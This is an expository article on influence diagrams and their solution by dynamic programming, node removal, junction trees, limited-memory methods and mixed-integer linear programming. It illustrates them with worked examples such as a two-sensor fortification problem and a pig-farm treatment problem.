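# Influence diagrams and how mixed-integer programming finds their optimal strategies

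## What an influence diagram contains and what solving it means

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem under uncertainty. Some of its nodes stand for uncertain events, some for decisions, and some for what the outcomes are worth. Arrows show which events affect the probability of others and what each decision maker knows when choosing. Tables give the probabilities and the utilities, which are numerical scores for outcomes. Solving the diagram means finding a rule for every decision so that the rules together give the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each rule gives one choice for each thing the decision maker might know by then.

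Analysts use influence diagrams in environmental management, software development and many other areas. Researchers in some fields call them decision networks or Bayesian decision networks (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). The first solution methods, from the 1980s, removed nodes from the graph one by one, or expanded it into a tree and worked backwards from the last decision. Since 2019 researchers have also translated the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimization problem in which some variables must take whole-number values, and solved it with general-purpose software.

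Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised the influence diagram in the 1970s. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) dates the invention to the middle of the decade, while Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor…* (2005) puts it in the late 1970s. The documents fit the earlier date better. Howard and Matheson's article *Influence Diagrams* cites a 1976 report, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, which they wrote with three colleagues under a contract from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. That contract began on 1 June 1974 with Matheson as principal investigator, according to Stanford Research Institute's progress report *Software Development for Decision Analysis*. *Influence Diagrams* was hard to get until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005, because readers had to track down a technical report from 1981.

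Horvitz recalls that Howard, Matheson and their team wanted computers to take over the tedious bookkeeping of decision analysis, and wanted a graphical language that both lay people and professionals could use. At first the diagram was only a way to write down a problem. Scott Olmsted and Ross Shachter later found ways to solve it directly (Shenoy, 2009, *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*).

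### Nodes, arrows and tables

*Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019) describes a monitoring problem small enough to work through by hand. The example below uses the paper's layout with illustrative numbers.

The load on a structure is high or low with probability 0.5 each. Two sensors report the load, and each is right with probability 0.8. Two operators each see only their own sensor's report, and each decides whether to fortify the structure at a cost of 15. Under a high load, the structure fails with probability 0.6 if neither operator fortifies it, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if both do. Under a low load, it never fails. The structure is worth 100 if it stands and 0 if it fails.

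| Node | Kind | States | Arrows come from | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, L | chance | high, low | none | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Report 1, R1 | chance | high, low | L | correct with probability 0.8 |
| Report 2, R2 | chance | high, low | L | correct with probability 0.8 |
| Action 1, A1 | decision | fortify, do nothing | R1 | none; the solution supplies the rule |
| Action 2, A2 | decision | fortify, do nothing | R2 | none; the solution supplies the rule |
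| Failure, F | chance | fails, stands | L, A1, A2 | 0.6, 0.5 or 0.1 under high load; 0 under low load |
| Utility, T | value | none | A1, A2, F | 100 if standing, minus 15 per fortification |

Chance nodes usually appear as circles, decision nodes as squares and value nodes as diamonds. An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it enters. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities depend on the state of the node at the tail. The failure node has arrows from the load and both actions, so its table needs a probability of failure for each of the eight combinations of those three. An arrow into a value node means that the utility depends on the node at the tail. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the state of the node at the tail before choosing.

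Shachter warns in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that arrows into a decision show only what the decision maker will have observed. People tend to ask what a decision "depends upon" and then draw arrows from everything that matters to it. In the sensor problem, whether operator 2 should fortify depends heavily on what operator 1 is likely to do, but no arrow runs from A1 to A2 because operator 2 cannot see operator 1's action. The example therefore lacks perfect recall, the assumption that every earlier decision, and the information it was based on, is known when later decisions are made.

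Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. A chance node is independent of every node that is not downstream of it, given the states of the nodes that point to it. R1 and R2 have no arrow between them, so the two sensors' errors are independent once the load is fixed. The readings are still informative about each other because they share a cause. If sensor 1 reads high, the probability that sensor 2 also reads high rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

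The graph may not contain a cycle, which is a route along the arrows that leads back to its start. In Shachter's medical example, the treatment affects whether the patient recovers, so the doctor cannot know the outcome when choosing the treatment. An arrow from recovery to treatment would therefore create a cycle. Without cycles, one can number the nodes so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one.

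The information set of node j, written I(j), is the set of nodes with an arrow into j. An information state is one combination of the states of those nodes. Operator 1 has the information set {R1} and two information states, a high reading and a low one. The failure node has three nodes in its information set and eight information states. The tables here hold exact probabilities, though some later methods allow them to be uncertain.

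### Why not draw a tree?

Decision trees, an older way to represent decision problems, have a separate branch for every possible sequence of events and choices. Shenoy works through one medical problem as both a decision tree and an influence diagram. A disease affects 10% of patients. It can cause a pathological state, which occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it. The state can cause a symptom, which appears in 70% of patients with the state and 20% of those without it. A physician sees only whether the patient has the symptom, then decides whether to treat.

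Those five percentages can be entered directly into the influence diagram but not into a tree, because a tree follows the order in which people learn things, and the physician sees the symptom first. The tree needs the probability of the symptom (0.3075), the probability of the pathological state given the symptom (0.4894), and other probabilities that the problem statement doesn't give. Shenoy counts 30 arithmetic operations to calculate them by brute force. The tree has 16 paths from root to tip. Its best policy is to treat if and only if the symptom is present, which gives an expected utility of 7.988.

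A tree with sixteen branches is manageable, but a tree for n two-valued variables has 2^n branches, and Shenoy notes that an explicit tree is infeasible at 50 variables. In an influence diagram, the size of each table grows instead with the number of arrows into its node. The tables in the sensor problem hold 34 entries, while a full tree would have 64 branches. With ten sensors and ten operators instead of two of each, and a failure table that covers every combination of actions, the tables would hold 6,186 entries and the tree would have 4,194,304 branches.

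Trees do have one advantage over influence diagrams, because they can leave out events that an earlier choice rules out. If an oil company orders no seismic test, it gets no test result, and the tree has no branch for one. In an influence diagram the test report is a node with a fixed list of states whatever happens, so Shachter's version of the oil problem gives the report an extra state, "not available". This state represents the missing result, but it makes the tables larger and adds many combinations that can never occur.

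An influence diagram describes the problem more compactly, but this alone does not guarantee that a computer can find the best decisions without going back to the millions of branches in the decision tree. Much of the later research is about how far a computer can avoid doing so.

### Paths, strategies and expected utility

Salo and colleagues define a path as a combination of one state for every chance and decision node, which describes one complete course of events. The sensor problem has six such nodes with two states each, so it has 64 paths. Sixteen of them are impossible because they combine a low load with a failure.

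For each path s, multiply together the probabilities of the states of its chance nodes, each taken from the row of the table that matches its information state:

$$p(s)=\prod_{j\in C} P\left(s_j \mid s_{I(j)}\right)$$

Here C is the set of chance nodes. For the path in which the load is high, both sensors read high, both operators fortify and the structure stands, p(s) is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288 and the utility U(s) is 100 − 30 = 70. The path has probability 0.288 only if both operators would fortify after high readings. If either would do nothing after a high reading, its probability is zero. Because p(s) assumes that the path's actions are taken, its values sum to 1 for each of the four combinations of actions, and so to 4 over all 64 paths.

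A strategy consists of one rule for each decision node, and each rule gives one alternative for each information state. Strategy variables represent these rules in a formula. For operator 1, the variable z(fortify | high) equals 1 if that operator fortifies after a high reading, and 0 otherwise. Each of the two operators has two possible readings and two alternatives, so there are eight strategy variables. For each operator and reading, exactly one variable must equal 1. This leaves four possible rules for each operator and 16 strategies for the pair.

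With these definitions the whole problem fits on one line, in the form that Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues (2023), in *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics*, give it:

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{s\in S} U(s)\,p(s)\prod_{j\in D} z\left(s_j \mid s_{I(j)}\right)$$

S is the set of all paths and D is the set of decision nodes. The product at the end equals 1 when the strategy matches the path at every decision and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only the paths compatible with the strategy.

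Suppose that both operators follow their sensors, fortifying after a high reading and doing nothing after a low one. Sixteen paths agree with this strategy, and 12 of those are possible. Grouped by the load and the number of high readings, they give:

| Load | High readings | Probability | Average utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 2 | 0.32 | 60 | 19.2 |
| high | 1 | 0.16 | 35 | 5.6 |
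| high | 0 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| low | 2 | 0.02 | 70 | 1.4 |
| low | 1 | 0.16 | 85 | 13.6 |
| low | 0 | 0.32 | 100 | 32.0 |

The contributions add up to 72.6. The next table gives the corresponding sum for every pair of rules. In the table, "oppose" means fortifying only after a low reading.

| Operator 1 \ Operator 2 | Never fortify | Follow sensor | Oppose sensor | Always fortify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
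| **Never fortify** | 70.0 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| **Follow sensor** | 66.5 | **72.6** | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| **Oppose sensor** | 63.5 | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| **Always fortify** | 60.0 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 65.0 |

The best strategy is for both operators to follow their sensors. Never fortifying comes second at 70, ahead of every strategy in which only one operator ever acts. This is because the first fortification costs 15 points but cuts the risk of failure under high load only from 0.6 to 0.5, which is worth 10. It is not worthwhile on its own, even for an operator who is certain that the load is high. The second fortification cuts the risk from 0.5 to 0.1, which is worth 40.

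Collecting terms makes this visible in the formula itself. Let h1 and h2 equal 1 if operators 1 and 2 fortify after a high reading, and let l1 and l2 equal 1 if they fortify after a low reading. The sum over 64 paths then shrinks to

$$70-3.5(h_1+h_2)-6.5(l_1+l_2)+9.6\,h_1h_2+2.4(h_1l_2+l_1h_2)+0.6\,l_1l_2$$

Every term with a single variable is negative and every product is positive, so any gain from fortifying comes from both operators doing it. If one operator's rule is fixed, the expression is linear in the other's variables. When both rules are being chosen, the products that make coordination worthwhile also make the expression nonlinear.

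The table also shows the value of the sensors. Without the arrows from R1 and R2 into the decisions, each operator would have to either always fortify or never fortify, and the best expected utility would be 70. The two readings therefore add 2.6 points. Shachter uses the same comparison to value perfect information. If both operators could observe the load itself, they would both fortify under a high load and do nothing under a low one, for an expected utility of 80, which is the most that any pair of sensors could achieve.

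Checking all 16 strategies by hand takes a few minutes, but slightly larger problems have far too many strategies to check this way. If each operator has a gauge with ten levels and a choice of three actions, each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules, and together they have about 3.5 billion strategies. That larger problem has only 60 strategy variables, so it is appealing to use a method that works with the variables and can rule out large numbers of strategies without listing them.

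### Linear programs with yes-or-no variables

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to fixed limits on other weighted sums of those variables. It can include 3x + 2y, but not x times y. Software solves large linear programs quickly. A mixed-integer linear program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Often these are binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1 and represent yes-or-no choices, as the strategy variables do. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) gives the general definition.

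Consider a waterworks that can sell up to 4 units of water and has a choice of two pumps. Pump A earns 3 per unit but costs 10 to install. Pump B earns 2 per unit and costs 5. Write a and b for the amounts that the pumps deliver, and u and v for the binary variables that equal 1 if the waterworks installs pump A or pump B. The program is

$$\max\ 3a+2b-10u-5v$$

$$a+b\le 4,\qquad a\le Mu,\qquad b\le Mv,\qquad a,b\ge 0,\qquad u,v\in\{0,1\}$$

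The constraints with M, a constant the modeler chooses, connect the amounts to the installations. If u is 0, the constraint becomes a ≤ 0, so pump A delivers nothing. If u is 1, it becomes a ≤ M, which has no effect as long as M is at least 4. Such constraints are usually called big-M constraints.

Pump A alone earns 12 − 10 = 2 and pump B alone earns 8 − 5 = 3, so the waterworks should install pump B. To find this answer, a solver first drops the whole-number requirement, so that u and v may take any value between 0 and 1. The result is called the linear relaxation. It allows every solution of the original program and many others, so in a maximization problem its optimum is an upper bound on the true one. *Projective Splitting Algorithms for Integer Linear Programming Part 1* (2014) notes that if the optimal solution of the relaxation has whole numbers wherever the original problem requires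 them, it is optimal for the original problem too.

With M = 8, the relaxation has the value 7. Its solution delivers 4 units with pump A while installing only half of the pump (u = 0.5) at half the cost. Half a pump can't be installed, so the standard next step is branch and bound, which *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes as the core algorithm of modern solvers. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value, here u, and splits the problem in two, with u = 0 in one part and u = 1 in the other. It then solves the relaxation of each part.

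For u = 0 the relaxed value is 5.5, now with half of pump B, so the solver splits again on v. With v = 0 there is no pump and the value is 0. With v = 1 the value is 3 and all the binary variables are whole, so this is a feasible plan and the best so far. The relaxation of the remaining part, u = 1, has the value 2, so no plan there can beat 3 and the solver discards it. After five linear programs the solver has found the best plan and proved that no better one exists. Discarding parts by their bounds saves no work in a problem this small, but in a large one a single bound can rule out billions of combinations.

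How often that happens depends on M. Any M of 4 or more allows the same real choices. With M = 100, the first relaxation can supply all 4 units with a twenty-fifth of pump A, and its value is 11.6, almost four times the true optimum. With M = 4, the first relaxation installs pump B in full and has the value 3, so no branching is needed. Modelers call a relaxation tight if its value is close to the true optimum. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2024) stresses how heavily solvers rely on tight relaxations in practice, and names smaller constants in the big-M constraints and cutting planes as remedies for loose ones. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones.

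Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced branch and bound in 1960, and *Operational Research* (2023), an encyclopedic survey of the field, traces its later combination with cutting planes. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) notes that the method guarantees optimality but not efficiency. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, so in practice nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and in the worst case the number of parts doubles with each binary variable. Typical cases have become far easier to solve, though. Hankimaa and colleagues cite an estimate that better hardware and software together made solvers about two trillion times faster between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. They take this as a reason to try mixed-integer programming on influence diagrams, which would have been hopeless a few decades ago.

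One obstacle remains before a solver can take the two-sensor problem, because its formula contains products such as h1h2 and a linear program may not. For binary variables there is a standard way round. Replace the product by a new variable w and add the constraints

$$w\le h_1,\qquad w\le h_2,\qquad w\ge h_1+h_2-1,\qquad w\ge 0$$

If both variables are 1, the third constraint forces w up to 1. If either is 0, one of the first two forces w down to 0. So w equals the product whenever both variables are 0 or 1, and four such replacements turn the collapsed formula into a mixed-integer linear program. In the relaxation, w can differ from the product. When h1 and h2 are both 0.5, the product is 0.25, but w can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and a maximizing solver will set w to 0.5.

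## Dynamic programming with full memory, 1986 to the 1990s

The first methods for solving influence diagrams settle the last decision first and work back to the earliest. *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (1995) describes all such algorithms as elaborations of dynamic programming's principle of optimality, which says that whatever has happened so far, the rest of the plan must be the best one for the situation reached. The methods assume that the decisions come in a fixed order and that the decision maker has perfect recall, so each rule may use every earlier observation and choice. Hansen (2021), in *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams*, interprets these assumptions together as the viewpoint of a single person with a perfect memory. Hankimaa and colleagues point out that the assumptions sacrifice some of the generality of the diagram, which can also represent several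 people who know different things.

The two-sensor problem has neither a fixed order nor perfect recall. The early methods would apply if both operators saw both reports and operator 2 acted second, after seeing what operator 1 did. A1 would then have arrows from R1 and R2, and A2 would have arrows from R1, R2 and A1. Operator 1's rule would have to cover four information states and operator 2's eight, so there would be 2⁴ × 2⁸ = 4,096 strategies instead of 16.

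### Rolling back a decision tree

Howard and Matheson solved a diagram by converting it into a decision tree. They required ordered decisions and perfect recall because these two conditions guarantee that the conversion is possible, according to *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (Zhang, Qi and Poole, 1993). The tree for the shared-report problem branches on the two reports, then on A1 and A2, and finally on the load and the failure. Rollback starts at the tips. At each uncertain event it replaces the branches with the probability-weighted average of their values, and at each decision it keeps only the best branch.

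The expected utility depends on q, the probability that the load is high given the two reports. It is 100 − 60q if nobody fortifies, 85 − 50q if one operator does, and 70 − 10q if both do.

| Reports | Probability | q | Nobody fortifies | One fortifies | Both fortify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both high | 0.34 | 0.941 | 43.5 | 37.9 | **60.6** |
| one high, one low | 0.32 | 0.5 | **70.0** | 60.0 | 65.0 |
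| both low | 0.34 | 0.059 | **96.5** | 82.1 | 69.4 |

Operator 2 decides last, so the calculation starts there. When both sensors read high and operator 1 has fortified, operator 2 compares 60.6 with 37.9 and fortifies too. If operator 1 has instead done nothing, operator 2 compares 37.9 with 43.5 and does nothing. Operator 1 can work out both replies in advance, so operator 1 compares 60.6 with 43.5 and fortifies. For the other readings, the same steps lead both operators to do nothing, so the best strategy is to fortify twice, but only when both sensors read high. Its expected utility is 0.34 × 60.6 + 0.32 × 70 + 0.34 × 96.5 = 75.8.

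Rollback needed only 12 comparisons, one for each information state, to pick this strategy out of 4,096. Rollback also finds the best choice in situations that never arise under this strategy. If operator 1 fortifies by mistake after mixed readings, operator 2 should fortify too, because 65 is better than 60.

The comparison relies on both assumptions. Because the order is fixed, operator 2 always chooses last. Under perfect recall, operator 2 knows R1, R2 and A1, and so knows exactly which point of the tree the pair has reached. Operator 2 can therefore take the larger of two numbers there without affecting any other branch, and operator 1 can treat that choice as settled.

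### Removing nodes and reversing arrows

Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) presented an algorithm that works directly on the diagram, without the tree. It removes one node at a time, leaving the best achievable expected utility unchanged, until only the value node remains. If a chance node points only to the value node, the algorithm averages it out. It removes a decision node by taking the maximum, provided that the decision maker knows every other node that points to the value node. It can simply delete a chance or decision node that points to nothing.

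In the shared-report problem, the failure node F points only to the value node T, so F is removed first. T then depends on the load and the two actions. Under a high load, T is 40, 35 or 60 for zero, one or two fortifications, and under a low load it is 100, 85 or 70.

The load L is harder to remove because it also points to both reports. The algorithm must first turn those arrows round with Bayes' rule. Start with the arrow from L to R1. Before the reversal, the diagram holds the probability of the load and the probability of each reading given the load. After it, the diagram holds the probability of each reading and the probability of the load given the reading:

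$$P(R_1=\text{high})=0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

$$P(L=\text{high}\mid R_1=\text{high})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5}=0.8$$

Shachter, in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, proves that one may reverse an arrow whenever no other directed route connects its two ends. With such a route, the reversal would create a cycle. Each of the two nodes also inherits the other's incoming arrows. L now has an arrow from R1, so when the algorithm reverses the arrow from L to R2, R2 acquires an arrow from R1 too. The new tables are:

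| R1 | R2 | Probability of R2 given R1 | Probability of high load given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.941 |
| high | low | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| low | high | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| low | low | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 0.04 / 0.68 = 0.059 |

These are the probabilities that the tree required from the start, but the algorithm gets them from small tables and never writes out the full joint distribution. However, the new arrow from R1 to R2 hides the fact that the two sensors' errors are independent once the load is fixed. Shachter warns that every transformation can lose information in this way, so some removal orders are much more efficient than others.

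L now points only to T, and averaging it out leaves T with arrows from R1, R2, A1 and A2. Operator 2 knows all of these except A2 itself, so the algorithm can take the maximum over A2 and then over A1. Averaging out the reports gives 75.8 again.

Shachter and Ndilikilikesha's *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (1993) reduces the arithmetic by allowing tables whose entries don't sum to 1, which avoids the divisions in Bayes' rule. After two high readings, for example, one can weight the utilities by 0.64 and 0.04 instead of 0.941 and 0.059. This multiplies every alternative's expected utility by 0.68, so the best alternative doesn't change.

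Shachter and Peot's *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (1992) shows that ordinary software for calculating probabilities can also solve decision problems. The method gives each alternative of the last decision the same probability and rescales the utility to lie between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as the probability of a "success". The best alternative is then the one most likely given a success. In the sensor problem, utilities run from −30 to 100. After two high readings and a fortification by operator 1, the rescaled values for operator 2 are 0.697 for fortifying and 0.523 for doing nothing. Given a success, the probability that operator 2 fortified is 0.697/(0.697 + 0.523) = 0.57, so fortifying is better. The method then fixes the rule for the last decision and repeats the calculation for the decision before it.

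### Utilities that add up or multiply

Early influence diagrams had a single value node, whose utility table is wastefully large when a problem runs over many periods. If the utility depends on a bridge's condition in each of ten years, and the condition has ten levels, a single table needs 10¹⁰ entries. If the utility is a sum of yearly amounts, each depending only on that year's condition, ten tables with ten entries each hold the same information.

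According to Hansen, this problem came to light when Tatman, a doctoral student of Shachter's, was trying to solve Markov decision processes with influence diagrams. In these processes, the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The 1986 algorithm was much slower on them than the standard method, which handles one period's reward at a time. Tatman and Shachter's *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (1990) therefore introduced "super value nodes", which combine the values of other value nodes. Hansen writes that with this change, node removal performs the same steps as the standard method and is just as efficient.

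Shachter and Peot work through a two-period case in which the first value depends on state 2 and the second on state 3. The decision maker sees state 1 before decision 1 and state 2 before decision 2. They first average out state 3 and then choose the best decision 2, which leaves the second value dependent only on state 2. State 2 now affects both value nodes, so it cannot be averaged out until the nodes are added together. Until then, the two values stay in separate small tables. After the addition, state 2, decision 1 and state 1 can be removed in turn. The rule for decision 2 depends only on state 2, although perfect recall would also allow it to depend on state 1 and decision 1. If each state has ten levels and decision 1 has three possible actions, the rule covers 10 information states instead of 300.

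Some utilities are products instead, as when each year's return multiplies the amount invested. The same approach works if no factor is negative. Multiplying the value of every alternative by the same positive number does not change which is best, so a factor from another period can be left out of the comparison, whereas a negative factor would reverse the ranking.

### Strong junction trees

Node removal changes the diagram as it goes along. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer's *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (1994) plans the whole calculation in advance. In the shared-report problem, the quantity to calculate is

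$$\sum_{R_1,R_2}\max_{A_1}\max_{A_2}\sum_{L,F}P(L)\,P(R_1\mid L)\,P(R_2\mid L)\,P(F\mid L,A_1,A_2)\,U(A_1,A_2,F)$$

The sums and maxima follow the order in which the operators learn and decide, and the computer evaluates them from right to left. Two neighboring sums or two neighboring maxima can change places, but a sum and a maximum generally cannot. In the problem without sensors, swapping a sum and a maximum would raise the answer from the correct 70 to 80, the value with perfect information about the load.

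To build the tree, one ignores the arrows into decisions and links any two nodes that point to the same node. One then drops the value nodes and all directions, and eliminates the remaining nodes in reverse order of time, starting with those that nobody observes, then the last decision, then whatever the decision maker observed just before it, and so on. Before removing each node, one links all its neighbors to each other. The node and its neighbors form a cluster. After discarding clusters contained in others, one can join the rest into a junction tree, in which any node in two clusters is also in every cluster between them. The tree is strong if it has a root towards which all calculations can proceed with sums and maximums in the right order.

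Eliminating F first in the sensor problem gives the cluster {F, L, A1, A2}, with 16 combinations of states. Eliminating L next gives {L, R1, R2, A1, A2}, with 32. Averaging over F in the first cluster produces eight numbers, one for each combination of load and actions, which are passed to the second cluster. Eliminating the remaining nodes there gives 75.8. The time order also allows L to be eliminated before F, but this would put all six nodes in one cluster with 64 combinations, as many as the full tree has branches. Jensen and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard.

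The reduction can be much greater for larger diagrams. The example in their paper has four decisions and 12 chance nodes, which fit into nine clusters of at most five nodes each. If every node had two states, the clusters would have 112 combinations of states in total, compared with 65,536 for the whole problem. The construction also identifies information that a decision doesn't need. In the example, the decision maker observes one event just before the second decision, but it matters only for the third.

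### The cost of remembering everything

Perfect recall makes each comparison simple but can make the number of comparisons enormous. Suppose an operator takes one binary sensor reading every month and then decides whether to fortify. By month k the operator remembers k readings and k − 1 earlier actions, so there are 2^(2k−1) possible information states. That is two states in the first month and 8,388,608 in the twelfth.

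Often most of the history is irrelevant. Shachter and Bhattacharjya's *Dynamic programming in influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2010) discusses a diagram in which the decision maker knows five things at the last decision and needs only one of them. The history is much less likely to be irrelevant if the true state stays hidden, because every old reading is then still evidence about it. When the hidden state changes from period to period and only its current value matters for the future, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Tatman's dissertation concluded that node removal was impractical for almost all POMDPs.

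Hansen gives the example of a robot that starts at a random place in a maze with 23 positions and has ten moves to reach the goal. At each step it senses which neighboring cells are walls, giving 13 possible observations, and it chooses one of four directions. Its moves sometimes fail. The rule for the last move alone must cover 13 × 52⁹ information states, or about 36 quadrillion. Variable elimination, a close relative of node removal, could not complete even this last stage in many hours. Value iteration, the standard method for POMDPs, solved the whole problem in less than a second.

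Value iteration replaces the history with a belief, meaning the current probability of each hidden state. In the sensor problem, the operators' final choice depends only on q, the probability of a high load, however many readings they have had. The value of each option is a straight line in q: 100 − 60q for doing nothing, 85 − 50q for fortifying once and 70 − 10q for fortifying twice. The line for fortifying once lies below at least one of the others at every q, so the method discards it. The other two cross at q = 0.6, so after any history the operators should fortify twice if q is above 0.6 and otherwise do nothing. The maze needed 123 such linear functions for all ten moves, and only 45 of them mattered for the robot's actual starting point.

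Hansen's 2021 algorithm combines the two methods. Ordinary variable elimination must remove every hidden node before it can remove a decision. Hansen's can remove the decision first, using linear functions for the hidden nodes and ordinary tables for the observed ones. It can work with beliefs near the end of a problem, where histories are long, and switch to histories near the beginning, where they are short. It also handles problems that must be reformulated before standard value iteration can solve them. In one variant of the maze, a robot that hits a wall cannot move on its next turn, so the previous position and action matter too. The algorithm's table for the last move has (4 × 23)² = 8,464 entries, compared with 52¹⁰ for ordinary elimination.

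The improvement depends on how many linear functions remain. Their number is hard to predict before the run, and in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. Hansen leaves choosing a good elimination order to future work. The method also keeps both original assumptions, because the decision maker needs the whole history to work out the belief.

When these assumptions hold and the relevant history is short, few methods improve on dynamic programming. It finds the exact optimum by adding, multiplying and comparing numbers, and needs no optimization solver. The shared-report problem takes only 12 comparisons, so a mixed-integer program would complicate it unnecessarily.

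### Limits that apply across branches

Dynamic programming requires settling each branch separately. A limit on the plan as a whole can make this impossible, even if everyone remembers everything. For example, the structure fails with probability 0.14 under the best shared-report strategy, but a regulator might allow at most 0.10.

There are two mixed branches, one in which only sensor 1 reads high and one in which only sensor 2 does. Each has probability 0.16, and fortifying twice in one of them lowers the overall probability of failure by 0.04. Fortifying twice in exactly one therefore just meets the limit, with an expected utility of 75.0. Fortifying twice in both is safer than the regulator requires but lowers the expected utility to 74.2. So the best plan fortifies twice in one mixed branch and not in the other, although their probabilities and utilities are identical. Rollback never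 compares one branch with another, so it provides no basis for treating them differently.

Subtracting a penalty from the utility whenever the structure fails, and then rolling back as usual, does not solve the problem. If the penalty is below 20 points, the operators fortify in neither mixed branch and exceed the limit. If it is above 20, they fortify in both. At exactly 20, the alternatives tie in both branches, and rollback does not show that the two ties should be broken in opposite ways.

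A cap on average spending causes the same difficulty, but a cap on spending within any single course of events does not, because the remembered history includes the amount spent so far. Risk measures such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes also connect the branches, since whether an outcome is among the worst depends on the rest of the tree.

### When each operator sees one report

In the original problem, each operator sees only one report and neither sees the other's action. The algorithm can remove F and L as before, which leaves T dependent on both reports and both actions. The next step would be to find operator 2's best action for each combination of R1, R2 and A1, but operator 2 knows only R2. Taking the maximum anyway gives a value of 75.8 and a rule that operator 2 cannot follow. That value is still an upper bound on the true optimum of 72.6, and sharing the information would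 add the difference of 3.2 points.

Operator 2 doesn't know R1 or A1. We can average over R1, which is high with probability 0.68 if R2 is high, but not over A1, which has no probability until somebody has chosen operator 1's rule. The next table shows how much the choice of rule matters. It gives the change in overall expected utility if operator 2 fortifies after a high or a low reading instead of doing nothing.

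| Operator 1's rule | Fortify after high reading | Fortify after low reading | Operator 2's best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| never fortify | −3.5 | −6.5 | never fortify |
| follow sensor | +6.1 | −4.1 | follow sensor |
| oppose sensor | −1.1 | −5.9 | never fortify |
| always fortify | +8.5 | −3.5 | follow sensor |

Operator 2 cannot choose a rule without knowing operator 1's. Starting with operator 1 does not help, because the same table applies with the names exchanged.

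The trouble comes from incomplete sharing of information, not from having two people, since two people who share everything can use rollback as if they were one. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, treat a team that shares its information incompletely as one person with imperfect recall. In the sensor problem, this person would read the first report, choose the first action and forget both before reading the second report.

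Some diagrams without perfect recall can still be solved one decision at a time. In 1993, Zhang and colleagues described a class of these diagrams, which they called stepwise-decomposable. In their example, an oil company first decides whether to order a seismic test and whether to drill, and later decides how to sell the oil. By then it knows the quantity and quality of the oil it has produced, so remembering the test result would not improve the decision. Operator 2 has no information that makes up for not knowing what operator 1 saw and did.

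## Decisions made without shared memory, 2001 to 2016

The two operators need a method that works when nobody knows the whole history. In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* provided one by dropping perfect recall. In their limited memory influence diagrams, the decision maker knows only the values of the nodes with an arrow into the decision. These diagrams can describe several people who act without sharing everything they know, as the operators do. They can also describe one person who deliberately ignores part of the history because a rule covering all of it would be too large to compute.

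Their example is a pig farm. A breeder raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig for the disease and may inject it with a drug, at a cost of 100. The test detects 80% of ill pigs and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. One pig in ten is ill in the first month. After that, the risk depends on the pig's health and treatment the month before:

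| Health this month | Probability of illness next month, untreated | Probability of illness next month, treated |
|---|---|---|
| healthy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ill | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The breeder keeps no records for individual pigs, so each treatment decision depends only on the pig's age and the current test result. That leaves four possible rules each month: never treat, always treat, treat only after a positive test, or treat only after a negative one. Over three months, this gives 64 strategies. With full records, the rule for the third month would have to cover 32 information states, and the total number of strategies would be 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion.

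Without records, the best strategy is to do nothing in the first month and treat pigs that test positive in the second and third. This earns 727 kroner per pig on average. An injection in the first month would be worth only about 82 kroner even for a pig that is certainly ill, because a cured pig may fall ill again before the sale and an uncured one can still get treatment later.

With full records the best result is 729, so record-keeping is worth about 2 kroner a pig. That strategy calls for treatment in the second month only if the first two tests were both positive, and in the third month if either the second or the third test was positive. Lauritzen and Nilsson print a different rule for the third month, which is to treat if the third test or both earlier ones were positive, but their strategy yields only 726.

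### Improving one rule at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson's algorithm, single policy update, works as follows:

1. Start with any strategy. A random one, which gives every alternative the same probability, is usually a good choice.
2. Pick one decision and set its rule aside. Hold all the other rules fixed, which turns those decisions into chance nodes.
3. For each information state of the chosen decision, calculate the expected utility of every alternative and adopt the best.
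4. Move on to the next decision. Stop when a full round brings no improvement.

The expected utility never falls and there are finitely many strategies, so the process must end at a local maximum, a strategy that no change to a single rule can improve.

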